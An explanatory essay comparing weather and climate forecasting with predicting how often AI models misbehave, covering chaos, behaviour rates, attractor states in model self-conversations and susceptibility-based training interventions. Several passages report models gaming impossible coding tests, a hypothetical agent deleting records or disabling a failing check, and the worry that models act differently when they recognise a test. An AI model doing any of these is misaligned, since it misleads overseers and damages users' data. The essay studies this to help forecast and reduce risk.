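# Predicting how often an AI system misbehaves and predicting what it will do: the weather and climate comparison

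## Why climate can be forecast when the weather cannot

Weather is the state of the atmosphere at a particular time and place. Climate is the statistics of many such states, including a town's average July temperature, the spread around that average, and the share of winter nights with frost. Nobody can forecast today whether it will rain in that town on one afternoon three months from now. But climate scientists forecast how its summers will change over decades if the concentration of carbon dioxide keeps rising, using different information from that used in a weather forecast.

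Similarly, the companies that build language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) cannot predict every answer a model will give or every action it will take, but they can measure how often it does something harmful and try to forecast that rate. This may be enough to keep such systems safe, just as rainfall statistics are enough to choose a crop. But catastrophes may come from actions so rare that the measured rates put no useful bound on how often they happen. How useful the comparison is depends on why climate can be forecast, and explaining that requires first explaining chaos.

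### Small errors in a simple system

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz supplied the standard example. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, took a layer of fluid with a warm bottom and a cool top and reduced its circulation to three numbers that change with time:

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = X(r − Z) − Y

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X is the strength of the circulation (its sign gives the direction of turning), Y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z is how far the temperature departs from an even decline with height. The constants σ and b depend on the fluid and on the shape of the rolls it forms. The constant r grows with the temperature difference between bottom and top, so it acts as a forcing, a condition imposed from outside that shapes the system's statistics. The equations contain no randomness, so the values of X, Y and Z at one moment determine their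 values at all later moments.

When r is below 1, the fluid stays at rest. Above 1, it can turn steadily in either direction, with X = Y = ±√(b(r − 1)) and Z = r − 1. Lorenz set σ = 10 and b = 8/3, for which steady turning becomes unstable at r ≈ 24.74, and chose r = 28, slightly above that threshold. He computed the solution in steps of 0.01 time units, starting from a slight disturbance of the resting fluid. The solution oscillated more and more widely about one of the two states of steady turning, crossed over to the other near step 1,650, and then went back and forth at irregular intervals. This trajectory, the sequence of states the system went through in that run, showed no repeating pattern.

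The system is chaotic because small errors grow into large ones. Gentine (2025) recounts in *Why Modeling Climate is More Challenging than Forecasting Weather* that Lorenz and the mathematician Ellen Fetter got a completely different forecast when they entered the starting values to three decimal places instead of six.

Two trajectories that start a small distance d apart are, on average, about d·e^(λt) apart after a time t, as long as the distance stays small. The growth rate λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. For Lorenz's parameters, *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data* (2025) gives it as 0.906 per time unit, and a separate calculation in *Structural Distinction in ODE and PDE Chaos* (2026) agrees to three decimals. An error of one millionth therefore reaches size 1 when e^(0.906t) equals a million, which happens after about 15 time units.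 If the starting state is measured a thousand times more precisely, the error reaches size 1 after about 23 units. Each thousandfold improvement in precision extends the forecast by only the same 7.6 units.

Lorenz found an even simpler version of the same mechanism. The height of each peak in Z almost exactly determines the height of the next. An idealised form of that rule starts with a number M between 0 and 1 and replaces it with 2M if M is below ½, or with 2 − 2M if M is above ½. The rule is easy to follow exactly by hand, but a small error in the first number doubles at every step, so a sufficiently tiny error becomes about a million times larger after twenty steps.

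(The exponent is an average, and it hides a good deal. Palmer (2006), in *Predictability of weather and climate*, followed clusters of nearby starting points through Lorenz's system and showed that some clusters hold together while others scatter. He imagined a world where every state on one side is frosty and every state on the other is frost-free, and a builder who wants to lay concrete. From some starting points the whole cluster ends up in frost and the forecast is firm. From others the cluster splits, and the best an honest forecaster can offer is a probability.)

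### The two-week limit

Lorenz declined to estimate from his three equations how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted. His results were consistent with a limit of a few days or a few centuries. The familiar two-week limit came from larger models. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. DelSole and Tippett (2017), in *Predictability in a changing climate*, cite a faster doubling time from later models, about 1.8 days for small errors, and also arrive at an upper limit of about two weeks.

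Better instruments will not push this limit back indefinitely, and the three equations are only part of the reason. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, argued that errors in motions too small for a global model to resolve reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so they cause errors of about one degree and one metre per second in the larger patterns, and those errors then double every three days, as if they had been there from the start. Even perfect measurement of the large patterns would leave a limit of a few weeks. At that range a forecast still produces plausible weather, but it is no more accurate than the long-term average for the time of year. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024) describes the limit in this sense.

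Vonich and Hakim have now challenged the two-week figure. They took GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and adjusted the starting states of 732 forecasts across 2020 to make each forecast match the weather that followed as closely as they could. Errors at ten days fell by 86% on average, and in 61 cases that they tuned over a longer window, some skill lasted to 33 days. These were hindcasts, though, because finding the right starting state requires knowing the outcome. When they gave the adjusted states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21% on day four, which suggests that part of the adjustment made up for GraphCast's faults.

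A follow-up study supports the same conclusion. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state unchanged, adjusted the model instead, and got similar gains. Much better starting states may therefore exist, but nobody has shown how to find one before the weather happens.

### What a long run settles into

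Lorenz also started runs from points far away from his first trajectory, and they still soon arrived at the same pair of surfaces. This happens because the equations squeeze sets of states as well as stretch them. During one circuit around a steady state, a small block of starting states shrinks to about 0.00007 of its original volume, flattening into a sheet even as its far ends move apart. The set of states that trajectories approach in this way is called the attractor.

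A very long run of the system spends some fraction of its time in each region of the attractor. These fractions are the same for almost every starting point, and together they form the long-run distribution (which mathematicians call a physical or SRB measure). According to *Strong Fast Invertibility and Lyapunov Exponents for Linear Systems* (2021), the only proof that this holds for the Lorenz system is Tucker's computer-assisted one. There is no proof for the atmosphere, and DelSole and Tippett treat the existence of such a distribution as an assumption that seems to hold in realistic climate models. A system may also have several long-run distributions, in which case its starting point determines which one it reaches.

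We can derive some facts about the distribution from the equations without computing a trajectory. Z stays within bounds, so its average rate of change over a very long run must be zero. The third equation then implies that the average of XY equals b times the average of Z.

Increasing the heating slightly, from r = 28 to r = 30, moves the two steady states from Z = 27 to Z = 29 and from X = ±8.5 to about ±8.8. Individual trajectories are as hard to forecast as before, but they now wander around different points, so their statistics shift too. *Predictability Basics*, lecture notes from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, explains the predictability of climate in this way. It adds that some researchers have argued that a forcing may change only how often the system is near each favoured state and not where those states are, which would make the change harder to spot in observations.

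### Two kinds of prediction

Lorenz's 1975 paper divided climate prediction into two kinds, a distinction climate scientists still use. He defined climate as the statistics of all the states of the atmosphere over a long but finite span. Prediction of the first kind starts from the present and forecasts what comes next, such as whether the coming winter will be colder than normal or the next century colder than this one. Prediction of the second kind estimates how the statistics would differ under other conditions, and it is, in Lorenz's words, "not directly concerned with the chronological order in which atmospheric states occur". His example was a doubling of carbon dioxide. The prediction is conditional, because it gives the effect of a doubling if one happens. Predicting whether one will happen requires a separate forecast of what people will do and how much fuel they will burn.

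Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first is now called initial-value prediction, which means forecasting a system's trajectory from knowledge of its starting state. The second is called forced prediction (or boundary-value prediction), which means forecasting how a system's statistics change when the conditions imposed on it change. Weather forecasting is also initial-value prediction.

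DelSole and Tippett make the distinction exact with probability distributions. Let p(y | o) be the forecast distribution of some quantity y, given today's observations o, and let p(y) be its climatological distribution for the same future date, which leaves today's observations out. If the two are identical, the observations add nothing and y is unpredictable in the initial-value sense. Forced predictability compares two climatological distributions instead, today's and the future one. Both comparisons can use the same yardstick, the relative entropy of two distributions p and q:

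R = ∫ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)] dy

The relative entropy R is zero only when the distributions p and q are identical. DelSole and Tippett show that total predictability, averaged over possible observations, is the sum of an initial-value part and a forced part. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation s and means a distance d apart, R is d²/(2s²), so it depends on how large a shift in climate is relative to the ordinary scatter around the mean.

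What counts as a forcing depends on what the model includes. Carbon dioxide is an outside condition for a model of air and ocean, but as the ICTP notes point out, it becomes part of the state if the model also includes a carbon cycle. Similarly, a forced prediction for the atmosphere alone can become an initial-value prediction once the model includes the ocean.

### Telling a forced change from chance

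Suppose a climate model runs once with today's carbon dioxide level and once with twice that level, and the second run has warmer summers. The extra carbon dioxide may have caused the warming, but so may internal variation, meaning the differences between runs that have identical forcing but start from slightly different states.

Researchers separate forced change from internal variation with an ensemble, a set of model runs under the same forcing from different starting states. They run one ensemble at each of two carbon dioxide levels. The spread within an ensemble measures internal variation, and the difference between the two averages estimates the forced change. In an invented example, a decade's average summer temperature varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. A single pair of runs would then typically differ by about 0.7 degrees even with no forced change.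 With fifty runs at each level, chance would typically produce a difference of only about 0.1 degrees between the averages, so a forced warming of 0.4 degrees would stand out clearly. Researchers can't average observations of the real Earth this way because they have only one run of it.

Lorenz noticed that the more predictable the climate is in the first sense, the harder it is to predict in the second. If the coming years depend strongly on the present state of the ocean, they are a poor sample of the long-run statistics, and a model has to run well past them before its averages estimate those statistics well.

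### Where the coin toss misleads

People often explain this with a coin. One toss is unpredictable, but ten thousand tosses come out close to half heads. In *What is predictability?*, Tippett and DelSole give a more careful account. They argue that 50% heads is a good forecast, and that the toss counts as unpredictable only because the forecast is the same for every toss. Their weather example is a Fourth of July picnic in Nyack, New York, where it rained on 33% of Fourths of July from 1991 to 2020. In April, that figure is about the best forecast anyone can give for the coming holiday.

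The coin illustrates how averages settle down. The share of heads in n tosses typically differs from one half by 0.5/√n, which is five percentage points for a hundred tosses and half a point for ten thousand. But that calculation assumes the coin stays the same, and the climate forecasts people care about most are for a climate that people are changing. The 33% for Nyack, however many years went into it, can't be used to predict how often it will rain there with twice the carbon dioxide. That requires a model of what causes rain and how carbon dioxide affects those causes. This is why, as Gentine describes, climate modellers typically start with equations for physics, chemistry and living systems and calibrate against observations only at the end.

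A formula that merely fits past data can fail under the conditions being forecast. Lorenz's example was the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, which some simple models calculate from temperature. The standard measurements behind that relation all come from a warm period between ice ages, so it may not hold in an ice age. More recently, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, found that machine-learning models that forecast the weather well up to 15 days ahead can fail to produce a realistic climate when run for a year, because they become unstable, drift or stop reproducing the seasons.

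The weather on successive days is correlated, unlike coin tosses. A warm ocean this month makes a warm ocean next month likely, so averages settle more slowly than they would if each day were independent. The same persistence makes seasonal forecasts possible.

### Forecasts that need both

Reichler and Roads (2003), in *The role of boundary and initial conditions for dynamical seasonal predictability*, tried to measure how much the atmosphere's starting state and sea temperatures each contribute to a forecast. They ran an atmospheric model through the seasons of 22 years, mostly in ensembles of ten. Some ensembles started from informative atmospheric states but used average sea temperatures. Others used observed sea temperatures but started from randomly chosen atmospheric states. They checked the forecasts mainly against other runs of the same model, which removes the model's own errors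 and so gives something like a best case.

The effect of the sea and land surface became detectable after about ten days. Over the Northern Hemisphere it took roughly four weeks to matter as much as the starting state, and the starting state alone still gave some skill after two months. There was no clean handover from one kind of prediction to the other. (A real forecaster would also have to predict the sea temperatures. That is feasible for a few months ahead in the case of El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific.)

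Forecasts for the next decade also depend on both initial conditions and external forcing. Knowing the present state of the ocean helps for the first few years, then less and less. Forcing matters more over time because greenhouse gases move the climatological distribution further from today's.

### Language models in brief

GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart, computes the state six hours later, and then uses its output as input for the next step. A language model works similarly on text. Its weights are the numbers adjusted during training, often many billions of them, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. The prompt is the text it starts from, such as a user's question along with the developer's standing instructions and any attached documents.

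The model uses its weights and the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. This process, called sampling, is why the same prompt can produce different answers. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from everything before it. Even if every token in a 200-token answer had a probability of 0.9, that exact answer would appear less than once in a billion attempts, although an answer with the same meaning might be almost certain.

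A rollout is one complete sampled run of a model on a prompt or task. A chatbot's rollout may be a single paragraph. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command to search the web, edit a file or run a program, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text from which the model produces its next step. An agent's rollout can contain thousands of steps and can change things outside the conversation. Deployment is the use of a model on real tasks after its release, inside or outside the company that built it. For a popular model, it consists of many millions of rollouts on prompts that nobody wrote down in advance.

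## What corresponds to weather and to climate in an AI system

In an AI system, weather corresponds to what differs from one rollout to the next, and climate to what stays the same across a great many rollouts or changes only slowly. For example, when two customers ask a company's customer-service model for a refund, the model's weights and the company's instructions are the same in both conversations, so they are part of the climate. The customers' wording and the tokens sampled are part of the weather, and because they differ, the two conversations soon have little in common.

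| In the atmosphere | In an AI system | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the air at the start of a forecast | The exact wording of the prompt | Well |
| The weather of the past few days | Earlier steps and tool results in a long task | Well, though the text only ever grows |
| Errors too small to measure | Rounding differences between runs | Partly, because engineers can remove them |
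| Nothing | The random draw of each token | No match |
| The composition of the air | The weights | Partly, because weights stay fixed between updates |
| Decades of emissions, which change that composition | Training, which fixes the weights | Partly, because developers choose the training |
| Sunlight and other outside conditions | Standing instructions, tools, and the mix of users and tasks | Loosely, because users react to the system |
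| Averages and frequencies | Dispositions and behaviour rates | Well, once someone states the population |

Standing instructions are text at the top of the prompt, and the model processes them the same way it processes the customer's question. They count as part of the climate only because the company puts them in every conversation.

A few sentences of instruction can change behaviour a lot. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety tests, describes coding tasks that a hidden fault made impossible. An automated classifier flagged 51% of the model's attempts as cheating, for example because the code merely returned the answers the tests expected. When the testers added a request for a general solution and told the model to report faulty tests, the share fell to 19%. The size of the effect evidently depends on the model's weights, since the same addition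 did not lower the share for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which went from 78% to 80%.

Training is also a forcing, on a slower timescale. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes training as a slow process and text generation as a fast one that runs while the weights are fixed. He also notes that the two are not fully separate. Examples in a prompt can act much like a training step, and text a model generates can end up in a later model's training data.

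### Dispositions and three probabilities

A disposition is the set of probabilities with which a trained system takes each kind of action in a given kind of context:

P(kind of action | kind of context)

For the customer-service model, one entry might be the probability that it grants a refund against company policy when an angry customer has no receipt. The entry covers a kind of action because people rarely need to predict the exact wording. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a marketing speech. The client wants wording nobody could have guessed, and only needs to know in advance whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid giving offence and sell the product.

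Someone has to choose the kinds of context, and a bad choice hides much of how a system's performance varies. The same paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all score 62.5% on average. One system's results depend on how winding the road is and another's on fog, while two others fail in no simple pattern. A passenger about to drive into foggy mountains can learn little from the average about how a system will perform there.

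It helps to separate three quantities that people tend to run together when they talk about how likely a model is to do something. The elicitation probability, p(x), is the probability that one rollout from a fixed prompt x shows the behaviour. The behaviour rate is the average of p(x) over a reference distribution D, which is a stated population of prompts:

R = Σ D(x) p(x)

The maximum elicitation probability is the largest value of p(x) among all the prompts that the model meets in use:

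M = max{p(x₁), p(x₂), …, p(xₙ)}

(A disposition is itself an average of p(x), taken over the prompts of one kind. So it can shift with the weights untouched, if people start sending different prompts of that kind.)

Two models can misbehave equally often but have very different values of M. Consider two invented models that each misbehave in one rollout out of 100,000. In the even model, every prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.00001, so M is 0.00001. In the patchy model, one prompt in 50,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.5 and all the others have zero, so M is 0.5. Over a million prompts, each model produces about ten incidents, so we can't distinguish them by incident count alone.

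That difference matters when the prompts change. If a new group of customers sends the dangerous prompts a hundred times as often, the patchy model's rate rises to one in 1,000, while the even model's stays the same. If a program sends one of the dangerous prompts a thousand times, the patchy model misbehaves about 500 times, and the even model has about a 1% chance of misbehaving at all. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen prompts would include a dangerous one only about 2% of the time.

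### Runs that start the same and end differently

The same prompt can give different answers even when tokens are not drawn at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours more probable tokens. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable one, so in theory the same prompt should always give the same answer.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

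The answers differed because of other people's requests. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds. The last digits of one user's calculation therefore depend on how busy the server is, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, those digits can determine which one the model picks. The researchers removed this variation, which weather forecasters cannot do, by rewriting the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. This made the system slower (in a separate test, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26).

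Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, ran a model with 1.5 billion weights at temperature zero and deliberately made small changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside it. Typically, the altered run at first produced the same tokens as the original, and the gap between their internal states could even shrink. Then the altered run produced a different token, and the two texts abruptly diverged. Roughly a tenth of the pairs followed some other pattern.

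Jaca and colleagues read these results as signs of chaos, but the results only partly resemble Lorenz's system, in which small errors grow exponentially on average. Exponential growth generally fitted their curves poorly, and they instead counted the tokens before the first difference. A token is either the same or different, so a disturbance can leave the text unchanged for a hundred tokens and then lead to entirely different text.

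Something closer to Lorenz's chaos can appear when researchers remove the picking of tokens altogether, though chatbots don't generate text this way. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studies a version in which the software feeds back a probability-weighted average of all the candidate tokens. This process involves no randomness, and whether it is chaotic depends on the temperature. The paper proves that nearby states draw together at a high enough temperature, and it rules out chaos at a low enough temperature as long as the two leading tokens stay clearly apart.

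In ordinary use, much of the variation between runs comes from sampling, which developers build in deliberately. Two rollouts with identical starting states can diverge at the first uncertain token, so measuring the starting state more precisely doesn't help predict how they will diverge. But developers can run the same prompt 10,000 times and count the outcomes. This gives them an ensemble of runs of the real system, whereas climate scientists can only run ensembles of a model of the climate.

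### Where long conversations end up

Long runs can also settle into recurring patterns. In the Claude Opus 4 tests, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them only a minimal prompt, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then moved on to elaborate thanks, followed by spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with strings of emoji or empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in each of 200 transcripts, about 96 times on average. An Anthropic researcher recalled in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that the conversations differed in flavour and in exactly where they ended, but followed a very similar pattern.

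Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. The behavior resembles Lorenz's attractor in that the region each run headed for was predictable even though the details were not. The comparison is inexact because, as Farid points out, the state of a text-generating model is the whole text so far, which grows with every token and so never returns to an earlier state. The term "attractor" can therefore apply only to the most recent stretch of text. The usual mathematics of long-run distributions also doesn't carry over directly, so statistics for an AI system mostly have to come from many rollouts instead of one very long one.

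How often conversations reached this end state also depended on the set-up. When the two copies could end the conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual phase. In automated safety tests, where the model had a task or role, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. The weights were the same in both cases, and the rate differed because the reference distribution was different.

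Conversations between a model and itself ended differently when the weights changed. For its Claude Mythos Preview system card in April 2026, Anthropic had each of several models talk to itself in 200 conversations of 30 turns. The spiritual ending appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none by models from the 4.5 generation onward. Of Claude Opus 4.6's conversations, 57% ended in exchanges of single emoji. Of Mythos Preview's, 55% ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end.

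Anthropic also tested what Mythos Preview does when a user repeatedly sends only "hi". Many of the conversations contained long invented stories, including one that had eleven animals and a villain named Lord Bye-ron. Each conversation was different, but they followed a fairly consistent pattern. The model spent about seven turns on the oddity of the situation, then picked a form of entertainment and escalated it over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji.

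Models from other companies show the pattern too. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of models from several companies debate 20 controversial topics, mostly for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and found that each model's debates tended to end in their own region of the space these numbers define.

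Their separation score is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It divides the average squared distance to the nearest other model's end points by the spread of the model's own end points, and they treat values above one as a sign of separation. But the formula cannot give a value below one, and two models with equal spread and completely overlapping end points would score two. Four of the eight models scored below two. The repeated runs are more convincing, because debates with different random seeds ended in similar regions and the models still separated when they had neutral roles instead of sides to defend.

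When Ko and Geiping paired different models in conversation, some influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku shifted other models towards its own style, such as its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano readily adopted its partners' style. So one model's weights alone aren't enough to predict the end state of a long conversation between two models.

### People and models that react

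The users of an AI system respond to its behaviour, and this changes the mix of prompts it receives. Someone who dislikes an answer rewords the question, and someone who finds wording that gets around a refusal may post it online. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* mentions users whose requests adapt over time to the model's earlier successes and failures. For the patchy model above, a few people hunting for the dangerous prompts could multiply the behaviour rate without any change to the weights. A forecast of that rate is therefore partly a forecast of what people will do. Climate projections also depend on human choices, through emissions, but people do not search for ways to trigger extreme weather as some users search for prompts that trigger misbehaviour.

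A model's text can also include a description of the model itself, whereas the atmosphere contains no such description. One of the Mythos Preview self-conversations opened with the line "I notice we've been set up to talk with each other", and every later token depended on that line. A model's view of its own situation is therefore part of the context that affects its disposition. This becomes a serious problem if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

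### One agent, one task, 500 steps

The definition of a disposition is easiest to apply to short conversations that resemble millions of others. It is harder to apply to a one-off task, such as when a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database. The job takes 500 steps, and at step 340 a check fails because of a problem the agent cannot fix. The agent could report the failure, switch off the check or delete the records that cause it.

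How likely the agent was to delete the records depends on which population of runs we compare this run to. That could be all reruns of the same task from the same starting point, all database migrations, all 500-step jobs, or everything this company asks of its agents. The run belongs to all of these populations, and each may have a different rate of deletion. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

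When estimating a rate over tasks, an agent's 500-step job counts as one observation, not 500. Each step builds on text the agent has already written, so a bad assumption at step 20 may still affect step 400.

Averaging over the steps can also mislead. Suppose the chance of a harmful action is one in 10,000 at every step, given that none has happened yet. Over 500 steps this comes to about 4.9%. Now suppose the chance is one in a million at 499 of the steps and 5% at step 340. The total is again about 5%, and the average per step is almost the same. But nearly all the risk now comes from the situation at step 340, and requiring a person's approval for that step could remove most of it.

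Reruns of the exact task are the narrowest population, and they give a well-defined elicitation probability. If the company had copied its records and software beforehand, it could run the agent a thousand times in the copy and count the deletions. Often an exact rerun isn't possible, because websites change between runs, other people answer the agent's messages differently, and some actions can't be undone. Even with a perfect copy, the measured rate applies to this one job and is weak evidence about the next.

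It is more practical to apply the definition to kinds of situation within a task. Let N_k be the average number of times that a task brings the agent into a situation of kind k, and let q_k be the probability that it then acts harmfully. The expected number of harmful actions per task is

Σ N_k q_k

This holds even when the steps depend on one another, as long as q_k is measured on situations like those the tasks produce. As a rough illustration, if one coding task in 20 includes a test that nobody could pass, and Claude Opus 4 cheats on those tasks at the rates Anthropic measured for it on impossible tasks, the expected number of cheats is about 2.6 per 100 tasks without the added instructions (0.05 × 0.51) and about 1 with them (0.05 × 0.19).

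The formula splits the forecast into a part about the work and a part about the model. A company may know fairly well how often its tests break, and a developer can set up broken tests on purpose and measure what the model does. Someone still has to judge how broadly to define each kind of situation. A broad kind, such as "a check that cannot pass", may provide thousands of cases to learn from, but they will mix harmless checks with checks that protect the only copy of the customer records. A narrow kind, such as "a check that cannot pass, on the only copy of the customer records, at step 340", fits the case almost perfectly, but the company may have seen it only once.

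## How trained dispositions respond when conditions change

A developer planning a training run would like to know how changing the training data would change the model's dispositions. Climate scientists answer a similar question about carbon dioxide by running a climate model at both the original and the changed level. Researchers can sometimes avoid the second run by observing how a system fluctuates when undisturbed and calculating from that how it would respond to a disturbance. This would be useful for AI because training a large model twice is expensive.

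### Predicting a response from fluctuations

Let φ be some quantity of interest, such as the share of requests that a model refuses, and let h be the size of a change in forcing. If the change is small enough, the average of φ moves in proportion to it:

⟨φ⟩ₕ ≈ ⟨φ⟩₀ + kh

The angle brackets mean an average, under the changed forcing on the left and the original forcing on the right. Physicists call this proportional relationship linear response. It is unremarkable by itself, since almost any smooth curve looks straight from close up. *Planetary Atmospheres as Non-Equilibrium Condensed Matter* (2011) explains the more useful result, the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which relates the response to correlations among the system's own fluctuations.

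The version for neural networks takes only a few steps to derive. Imagine a cloud of trained networks with different weights w, each with a probability proportional to e^(−N·L(w)). Here L(w) is the network's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its training data, and N controls how strongly the cloud favours low loss. Now replace a share h of the training data with a new kind of text. The loss becomes L(w) + h·ΔL(w), where ΔL(w) is the network's loss on the new text minus its loss on the old. This multiplies each network's probability by e^(−Nh·ΔL(w)), apart from a factor common to all of them, so networks that happen to be good at the new text become more probable. Differentiating the average of φ at h = 0 gives

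k = −N · Cov(φ, ΔL)

The covariance, Cov(φ, ΔL), is the average of the product φ·ΔL minus the product of the two averages. Every term on the right-hand side is a property of the old cloud, so nobody has to train on the new text.

Suppose the cloud has three equally probable networks, which refuse 10%, 20% and 30% of requests and have ΔL values of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, respectively. The covariance is −0.0067, so with N = 100 the coefficient k is 0.67. Replacing 1% of the data should therefore raise the average refusal rate from 20% to 20.67%, and the exact calculation agrees to two decimals. For replacing 30% of the data, the formula gives an average of 40%, which is impossible because no network in the cloud refuses more than 30% of requests. The exact answer is 29.5%.

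The formula has another weakness that matters for safety. If no network in the cloud ever shows a behaviour, the covariance is zero, so the formula predicts no change in that behaviour, no matter what the new text contains.

Climate scientists have had mixed results with this method. *Revising and Extending the Linear Response Theory for Statistical Mechanical Systems* (2018) describes a simplified climate model in which fluctuations were fairly good for estimating the response to one forcing and almost no use for another. One reason is that a forcing can push the system in a direction it never moves by itself. *Planetary Atmospheres* reports only qualitative agreement in a full model of the atmosphere, and warns that the calculation needs long records.

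Researchers have had more success applying a known forcing to a climate model, recording how the averages respond over time, and using that record to calculate the response to other forcings of the same type. *Edge States in the Climate System* (2016) describes the results as convincingly good and notes that the method can predict both the change in the global average and where the climate changes. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to train some models on altered data and use their responses to forecast the next model's response.

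### Susceptibilities of neural networks

A finished network has one fixed set of weights, so it has no fluctuations to observe. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) created artificial fluctuations with a sampling algorithm that moved the weights around near their trained values, favouring settings with low loss. The result was something like the cloud described above. They called the resulting response coefficients susceptibilities, after the physical quantity that measures how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field.

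Researchers perturbed a language model with only 3 million weights by making a small shift in its training data towards, for example, program code or legal text. They measured the response of each of its 16 attention heads, the parts of the network that use earlier tokens to help predict the next one. For each head, they tracked how much the loss varied when only that head's weights varied. The pattern of responses separated heads that continue repeated sequences from heads with other functions.

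Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to a model with 14 million weights and found 510 groups of text that produced similar responses. The groups stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. This is mildly encouraging for learning about large models from small ones, although the groups concern things like punctuation and mathematical notation.

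Testing whether susceptibilities can forecast anything requires changing the data and retraining. Wang and Murfet (2026) did this in *Patterning* by using the formula in reverse, choosing the change they wanted and calculating which training examples to emphasise. In the 3-million-weight model, ignoring the examples that the method associated with repeated sequences almost entirely prevented the corresponding heads from forming, and emphasising them made the heads form sooner, as most people would have expected.

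In their other experiment, a harder test, Wang and Murfet trained small networks to judge whether strings of brackets were properly nested. A network could score perfectly in training either by checking the nesting or by just checking that there were as many closing brackets as opening ones. Only strings withheld from training could reveal which rule it had learned. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that should make one rule or the other less likely, added more examples like them, and trained 100 networks on each altered dataset. All 100 networks learned to count when the added examples were chosen to discourage nesting. Examples chosen to discourage counting raised average accuracy on the withheld strings from 31% to 50%.

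But one step of the second forecast was wrong. The added examples were expected to raise a measure of the counting rule's complexity, but they lowered it for both rules. They lowered it more for nesting, which happened to favour nesting anyway. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear approximation.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports the largest retraining test so far, on a reward model with 9 billion weights. Reward models score answers, and developers use them to train chatbots. They tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers, even when those answers are wrong. Wang and colleagues estimated how each of 74,508 training comparisons affected this bias, changed their weighting accordingly and retrained the model with five different seeds. On test cases where style favoured the wrong answer, accuracy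 rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. The same weighting gave similar gains on 2-billion and 27-billion-weight models from the same family, but a gain of only 2.8 percentage points on a model from another family.

The method also had a large side effect. On safety questions where the model should prefer an answer to a refusal, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% in the cases where style favoured the right answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 comparisons in which a short refusal had lost to a much longer answer. Restoring the normal weighting of those comparisons undid about two thirds of the drop. When they instead calculated susceptibilities for each subject separately and set a target for each, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. The method can therefore deal with side effects, but only if researchers think to measure the affected behaviour beforehand.

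Wang and colleagues chose the target and strength of the intervention by trial, and they acknowledge that the change was far outside the linear range. They credit the theory only with the direction of the change. Their result is therefore useful for improving a model but weaker as a precedent for forecasting, because forecasting a behaviour rate requires predicting its size.

The artificial fluctuations themselves are also in doubt. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) examined the usual sampling algorithm on a model with a billion weights. With standard settings, the algorithm moved each weight by several times the weight's own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained model's neighbourhood. With settings tight enough to preserve the predictions, the samples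 mostly reflected the settings and contained little information about the loss.

### Narrow training and broad changes

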